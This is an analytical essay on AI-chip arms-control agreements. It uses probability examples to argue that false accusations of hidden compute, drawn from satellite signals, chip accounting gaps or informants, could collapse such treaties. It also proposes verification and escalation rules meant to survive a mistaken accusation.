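The limits of satellite images matter most when outsiders cannot visit a site. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's military was building a complex of about 1,500 acres, about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. According to AsiaNews (2025), American intelligence believed it would be a wartime command centre with bunkers for China's leaders. A former American intelligence official told the Financial Times that the site's size and partly buried design suggested it would replace an old command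 centre in the nearby Western Hills. Global Construction Review reported that the Chinese embassy said it was "not aware of the details".

Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has suggested another use for the complex. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, August 2025), he wrote that China "may be considering" it for an enormous data centre to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as human-level intelligence. He also wrote that there was little public evidence that the Chinese state saw an AGI breakthrough as a serious threat in the medium term, and that many of China's AI data centres were reportedly unused.

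Webster set out the idea more fully in a newsletter piece, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. He argued that the site is large and that its military purpose would explain heavy security. Builders could put computing halls underground, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. Training a very large model also works better at one site than at several distant ones, because the chips must constantly exchange data.

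This evidence shows that the site might suit a secret data centre, but not that China is building one. A command centre for nuclear war would also be large, guarded and partly underground, so those features hardly favour one explanation over the other. The fences and tunnels at Kumchang-ri were similarly ambiguous. The lake was presumably there before the army planned anything, so it is also weak evidence of a data centre.

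Webster was open about the weakness of his evidence. He wrote that he had found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities at the complex in his "preliminary, non-specialist review". He added that a Chinese government committed to a secret programme would try to conceal any evidence. That is true, but, as with the searches in Iraq, finding nothing still does not support the suspicion.

Suppose there was a 10% chance that the complex contained a data centre. If an amateur had a 30% chance of spotting its power and cooling equipment, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 7%. If a trained analyst with better images had a 70% chance, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 3%. Neither search could rule out a data centre that China has planned but not yet built.

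Nobody has shown that Webster's suggestion is false, and he presented it as a possibility rather than an accusation. Power supply would be a better test than security or size. The published plan for Colossus was for 300 megawatts, and a command centre probably needs far less. Power lines and substations on that scale would make the idea more plausible, though they could serve something other than AI chips.

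## How a false accusation could break a limit on AI chips

No international agreement limits how many AI chips a country may hold or what it may train with them. Researchers have proposed several such agreements, and some of the proposals describe how the parties would deal with a suspected cheat. A false accusation could do more damage under such an agreement than it did in the Yinhe affair or at Kumchang-ri, because each party might believe that a rival with hidden chips could gain a decisive lead before anyone finished checking.

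### What the proposals would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, fears that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. Four of its researchers have drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any AI training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor runs above 10²². Large runs need thousands of specialised chips, so the coalition would enforce the ban mainly by tracking chips. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet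 have the political will for this. They also expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

How governments might check such rules is the subject of a working paper from the think tank RAND. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips
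- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

They warn that a determined government could probably get round the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them. Devices attached to known chips also cannot find unknown ones. To look for undeclared chips or data centres, inspectors would rely heavily on sales records, informants, satellites and spies.

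The most recent proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It recommends that the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit. Companies would keep training AI there, under a ceiling on its abilities that both governments would raise together. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects to trace about 98.5% of existing chips.

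The group also estimates that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario assumes a world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so this would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million. Such an operation might well leave *ambiguous* evidence, but an honest country's poor records might do the same.

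### From a suspicious signal to an attack

Suppose the draft treaty is in force, and American analysts find that China has bought 30,000 more chips than it has declared or reported as scrapped. Satellite images show a new electricity substation beside an army depot that has no obvious use for the power. An engineer from a Chinese cloud company then asks for asylum and says the army has built a secret data centre there. China could just as easily collect evidence like this against the United States.

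All three signals could appear without a violation. Companies throw away broken chips without recording it, a depot may need electricity for other things, and the engineer may be lying or repeating a rumour. The draft treaty would give the engineer a reason to lie, because it offers asylum to whistleblowers who report concealed chips, and to their families. Curveball probably invented his mobile plants to get asylum in Germany. The offer is still sensible, since hidden data centres may be almost impossible to find without insiders, who would need protection from their own government. But before relying on an insider's story, investigators would have to establish where that person had worked.

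Washington would now notify Beijing and the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter limit because AI changes quickly. Five days may be enough to explain a substation, but not to trace 30,000 chips through hundreds of companies. An honest government might send an incomplete answer, or a hurried one that it later had to correct, and either would look evasive. If a newspaper reported the charge in the meantime, as happened with Kumchang-ri, both governments would find it harder to back down.

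The United States could also ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site that another party suspects. China would then have to choose between looking guilty and letting inspectors into the depot, where they might learn secrets about weapons or codebreaking that had nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want anyone to monitor their computers. If China refused, the other parties could presume a violation, which Baker and colleagues note is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation.

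Presuming that a state is guilty if it refuses an inspection gives states a strong reason to cooperate, but it treats refusal as stronger evidence than it is. If guilty states would refuse to open a military site 90% of the time and innocent ones 40% of the time, a refusal should raise the estimated chance of guilt from 10% to only 20%.

With the matter unresolved, the United States might suspend its own obligations. Its leaders would fear that China was already training a banned system, so they might restart large training runs and buy more chips. China would know it was innocent and could easily conclude that the charge had been a pretext. It might then expel the auditors and move chips out of monitored buildings to protect them from attack. To American analysts, this would look like hiding chips. China would now in fact have hidden compute, and later discoveries of it would seem to confirm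 the original accusation.

The draft offers a falsely accused country no safe way to leave. A party must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips before leaving, and other parties may still attack it afterwards if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues included these terms because a country that left with its chips could start racing at once. But a government that expected to lose its chips whether it stayed or left might prefer to break the agreement openly.

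The last step in the draft is "Protective Actions". If there is "credible evidence" that a state is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to, any party may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the acting party must state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop. Outside emergencies, it should try sanctions and similar measures first. The Executive Council reviews each action and may penalise an unjustified one, but the draft does not require the acting party to wait for the Council's decision.

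Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves whether or not a treaty mentioned self-defense, and that clear rules should deter cheats and limit abuse. Those are good reasons to write rules down, but the evidence required is the draft's weak point. The draft allows a challenge inspection on "credible information" and an attack on "credible evidence", and officials in a hurry could easily treat the two phrases as the same. The word "credible" also misled readers of the NIE about Curveball.

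Operation Desert Fox, one of the precedents the draft cites, illustrates the danger. The bombing of Iraq in December 1998 aimed to reduce Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction, but the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Scher and colleagues cite such cases to show that states are willing to act this way, not that they were right to do so.

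### Most flags would be false

Suppose the parties screen 1,000 buildings that could hold hidden chips, and one of them does. Suppose also that their methods flag a building with hidden chips 90% of the time and a building without them 1% of the time. On average, they would flag about 10 of the 999 buildings without hidden chips and 0.9 buildings with them. The chance that any particular flag is right is therefore 0.9 divided by 10.9, or about 8%.

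The figure of one violator in 1,000 buildings is an assumption, and the true rate could be lower. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025, though an agreement might give governments a reason to build some.

The number of false flags also depends on how small a group of chips the parties look for. According to Baker and colleagues, 100 high-end gaming cards have the same computing power as 33 H100s. About 50 of those cards would therefore match the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and an animation studio or a large gaming café might own that many. The treaty's definition of an AI chip would determine whether the limit applied to them. If a country had 10,000 such places to screen, a 1% error rate would produce about 100 false flags, while the draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. For this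 reason, among others, Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

A false alarm does little harm if someone checks it and drops it. The agreement is in danger when the check also goes wrong and convinces the accuser that an innocent party has cheated. Suppose the parties investigate 10 false alarms a year, and each has a 2% chance of being wrongly confirmed. The chance of at least one wrongful confirmation is then 18% in a year (1 − 0.98^10) and 87% over ten years (1 − 0.98^100).

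Investigators would have to cut the chance of error from 2% per flag to about 0.1% to bring the ten-year risk down to 10%. Halving both the number of flags and the error rate would only reduce the risk to 39%. These calculations treat the errors as independent. If many errors had the same cause, such as a wrong assumption about how Chinese data centres use power, they could lead to several false accusations in the same year, which would seem to confirm each other.

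The parties to an agreement meant to last for decades should therefore expect to face a convincing false accusation, and the agreement's rules have to let them survive one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the executive who claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. They argued that if one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres, and that fear of this should discourage any country from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

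Unlike a treaty, the proposal doesn't need anyone to sign it, and a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run does far less harm than a missile. But a country would still need to know what its rival was doing. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that this is harder than the proposal's supporters acknowledge. A government might miss the project it most feared, or misread what it saw and sabotage a harmless data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommended more openness about data centres and clearer rules for escalation. These measures should reduce such mistakes but would require some of the same cooperation as a treaty.

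Sabotage also tempts governments to act on very weak evidence. The defence of the al-Shifa strike rests on the rule that an attack is justified if *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *p* is the probability of guilt, *L* is the harm that the attack would prevent, and *C* is the harm that it would do to an innocent target. Someone who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone might put *L* at 1,000 times *C*, which would justify an attack whenever *p* is above 0.1%. A flag that is right 8% of the time is far above that threshold, so a government following the rule would attack every flagged building, including the roughly ten that were innocent.

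This reasoning wrongly includes only the building in *C*. If the wrongful attack also destroyed an agreement that was preventing the same catastrophe, *C* would include part of *L*. Even if losing the agreement did only a tenth as much harm as *L*, the required probability would rise to about 9%, and a single flag would no longer justify an attack. The rule also leaves out the option of checking again, which is often better than either attacking or doing nothing. The argument for haste is much stronger if a hidden project could succeed within weeks than if it would need years.

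### How an agreement can fail when nobody cheats

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter published a model in which cooperation sometimes breaks down even though no one cheats. In the model, a group of companies agrees to restrict output to keep prices high. Each company can see the market price but not how much the others sell, so it can't tell whether a low price means that someone is cheating or that customers are buying less.

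The companies therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all abandon the restrictions for a fixed time and then resume cooperating. If the trigger price and the length of the price war are right, cheating is unprofitable and nobody cheats. Price wars still occur, because demand is sometimes weak. The companies can work out that weak demand must have caused the low price, but they have to fight the price war anyway. If they forgave low prices, cheating would become profitable.

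The same logic applies to a limit on chips. Let *a* be the chance of an alarming signal in a year when everyone complies, *b* the chance when one party cheats, *G* that party's yearly gain from cheating and *S* what it loses if the others respond with a suspension. Cheating does not pay as long as

(*b* − *a*) × *S* ≥ *G*

If *a* is 10%, *b* is 60% and *G* is 10 units of whatever the parties value, a party must lose at least 20 units from a suspension. Honest parties will suffer a suspension about every ten years and lose an average of 2 units a year. They cannot avoid this by agreeing to a smaller *S*, because somebody would then cheat. Better evidence would greatly reduce their losses. If the false alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, a loss of 17 units per suspension would be enough, and honest parties would lose less than 0.2 units a year.

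A false accusation could do more damage in real life than in the model, for two reasons. The model's price wars end on schedule, but if a government used a suspension to train a banned system, that would be hard to undo. North Korea, for example, kept the plutonium it extracted after the Agreed Framework collapsed. The companies in the model also all see the same price, whereas a government might suspend an agreement over intelligence that the accused had never seen and could not answer.

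Naci Cankaya, a researcher on AI verification, describes a similar dilemma for the devices that would monitor chips. A mismatch in their records might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit of memory. If the parties routinely excuse mismatches as malfunctions, a cheat can disguise tampering as one, and the devices deter nobody. But if the parties treat every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will soon end the agreement.

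Cankaya proposes that the parties test the equipment beforehand to learn which errors it commonly makes, and agree on how many to expect. They would also agree on an investigation that always ends by attributing an anomaly to error or to malice. This could work well for monitored chips, because engineers can run them thousands of times to measure the false alarm rate. Nobody can run such tests to measure how often informants lie or how often a suspicious substation has an innocent explanation.

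### How chips differ from chemical and nuclear weapons

Inspectors would have a great advantage with chips that they lacked in Iraq, because very few companies can make advanced chips and those companies' records could show how many exist. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but a chip factory would be far harder to hide than a laboratory making nerve agent.

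Chips are also separate objects that inspectors can count, unlike the anthrax that Iraq poured into the ground, which led to a dispute over how many litres there had been. But good production records do not prevent an accounting gap, because chips wear out within a few years and owners resell, break and scrap them. If a country lost track of 1% of 2 million chips, 20,000 would be missing, nearly ten times as many as DeepSeek said it had used to train V3.

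China's government might not know how many AI chips are in the country, because smugglers have probably brought in hundreds of thousands, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. The buyers might not admit to having them, so the government could make an honest declaration that was badly wrong. If American investigators then found the chips, they would have good evidence that the declaration was false but much weaker evidence that the government had lied.

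Unlike nerve agent, AI chips have ordinary civilian uses. Undeclared chips could be running a chatbot, designing drugs or training a banned system, so inspectors would need to learn what the chips had been doing as well as where they were. If somebody bombed the building first, the wreckage might show how many chips it had held, but perhaps not what they had been used for.

An AI chip also leaves no chemical trace that could show whether an empty computer hall held chips last week. An owner can move chips quickly too. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so one large lorry could carry 1,000 chips. To make removal harder, the draft treaty gives an accused country only 24 hours to admit inspectors and allows officials to watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. These measures would not help if someone had warned the owner a week earlier.

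The building is harder to change. A hall for tens of thousands of chips needs heavy power lines, transformers and cooling, and an accused government could not remove all of these overnight, just as North Korea could not easily have reshaped the tunnels at Kumchang-ri. If inspectors found that a hall had too little power for the alleged number of chips, they could largely clear the site. They would learn much less from an empty hall with plenty of power.

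### Rules for surviving a mistake

The parties could agree in advance to tolerate some missing chips. Without such a margin, ordinary bookkeeping errors would constantly produce accusations. The size of the margin should depend on how much harm hidden chips could do. Under Plan A, legal computing power would keep growing, and *Introducing Plan A* calculates that a country secretly using the untraced 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, governments would have plenty of time to investigate. The same hidden stock would matter more under a stricter agreement. If the world had 200 million chips in legal use, 500,000 hidden ones would add only 0.25%, but if the agreement had cut legal use to 5 million, they would add 10%.

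The main objection is that a cheat could treat the margin as an allowance. A country with 2 million chips and a yearly margin of 0.5% could hide 10,000 chips a year, or 50,000 in five years, so the margin would have to apply to the running total. Hidden chips would also become more useful as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to train a given AI system by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a hidden stock could do training that would take 27 times as many chips today. Their draft would restrict research into such methods, but if the restrictions failed, the parties would have to keep shrinking the margin, which would cause more false alarms.

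Challenge inspections can settle many doubts if the accused trusts them to protect its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest automatic tests that would show inspectors only whether a data centre had complied, not its code or data. The draft treaty would let both the accuser and the accused approve the members of each inspection team. Much of the technology for confidential checks does not exist yet. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of research topics connected with the AI Futures Project's scenario, includes privacy-preserving audits among its top priorities for faster development.

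A bigger obstacle is that the draft requires the Executive Council to approve every challenge inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This protects an innocent country from harassment, but it also lets a guilty one avoid inspection and leaves the accuser with only its suspicions and no recourse but force. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council members vote to stop it. If the draft adopted this rule, its limit of 20 inspections a year would still restrain a country that made accusations just to disrupt its rival.

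Two independent teams can test some kinds of evidence, as they could have tested the soil sample from al-Shifa. With monitored chips, each side could analyse the same power readings or repeat the same piece of declared computing on its own equipment. In the example of 1,000 buildings, a second, independent test with the same accuracy would leave only about 0.1 innocent buildings flagged on average, and a building that failed both tests would be guilty about 89% of the time. But the real violator would fail both tests only 81% of the time.

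The tests might not be independent, however. If both teams assumed that only AI chips could produce a certain level of heat, they would both make the same mistake. Two teams also can't test an informant's claim separately, as they could test two halves of a sample. A second service can question the same person, but it may only hear the same lie again.

Accusers could also state how confident they are in each part of an accusation, as American officials did over Syria's reactor. They might be 80% confident that a site held undeclared chips, 40% confident that the government knew and 10% confident that anyone had used them for banned training. Other governments could then see that the evidence justified an inspection but not an attack. Baker and colleagues expect verification to produce a probability, such as a 90% chance that a party is complying.

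These numbers would help only if leaders let them affect the response. Anyone who thinks the stakes are high enough will find 10% alarming, and a government that wants a confrontation can quote the 80% and leave out the rest. Analysts also could not easily check how accurate their estimates were, because there would be few confirmed violations to compare them with.

A fixed order of investigation would limit what an accuser could do before the facts were clearer. Baker and colleagues list five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The parties could set a deadline for each.

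| Response | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The accused answers questions | A guilty state can lie |
| Focused investigation | Inspectors and intelligence services concentrate on one site or organisation | It costs more, and other places get less attention |
| More intrusive checks | Inspectors learn more than whether a test was passed, and may finally read the code | It may expose secrets |
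| Precautionary pause | The accused turns off some or all of its declared data centres | It is very expensive and does not stop undeclared ones |
| Partial penalty | The parties impose part of a punishment, or impose it with some probability | It may punish an innocent state |

The pause is less useful when the charge concerns hidden compute, because it would assure the accuser only that the declared data centres were idle while a guilty country kept its secret site running. An innocent country would lose billions of dollars. A country could also use repeated accusations to slow down a rival. If the parties allowed pauses, they could require the accuser to turn off a similar amount of its own computing power, so that a false charge would slow the accuser down too.

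An honest country needs time during an investigation to find its records, but a cheat could use that time to move its chips. The parties could send inspectors to secure a suspected site within a day and then allow the accused country months to produce its records.

Some investigations will still end without an answer, perhaps with an empty hall, a large power supply and an informant whose claim nobody can confirm or refute. The agreement would need a rule for such cases, which could keep the case open, give inspectors the right to return at any time and forbid any penalty or attack unless inspectors found something new. A guilty country might escape punishment, but it would have to keep its chips away from the site.
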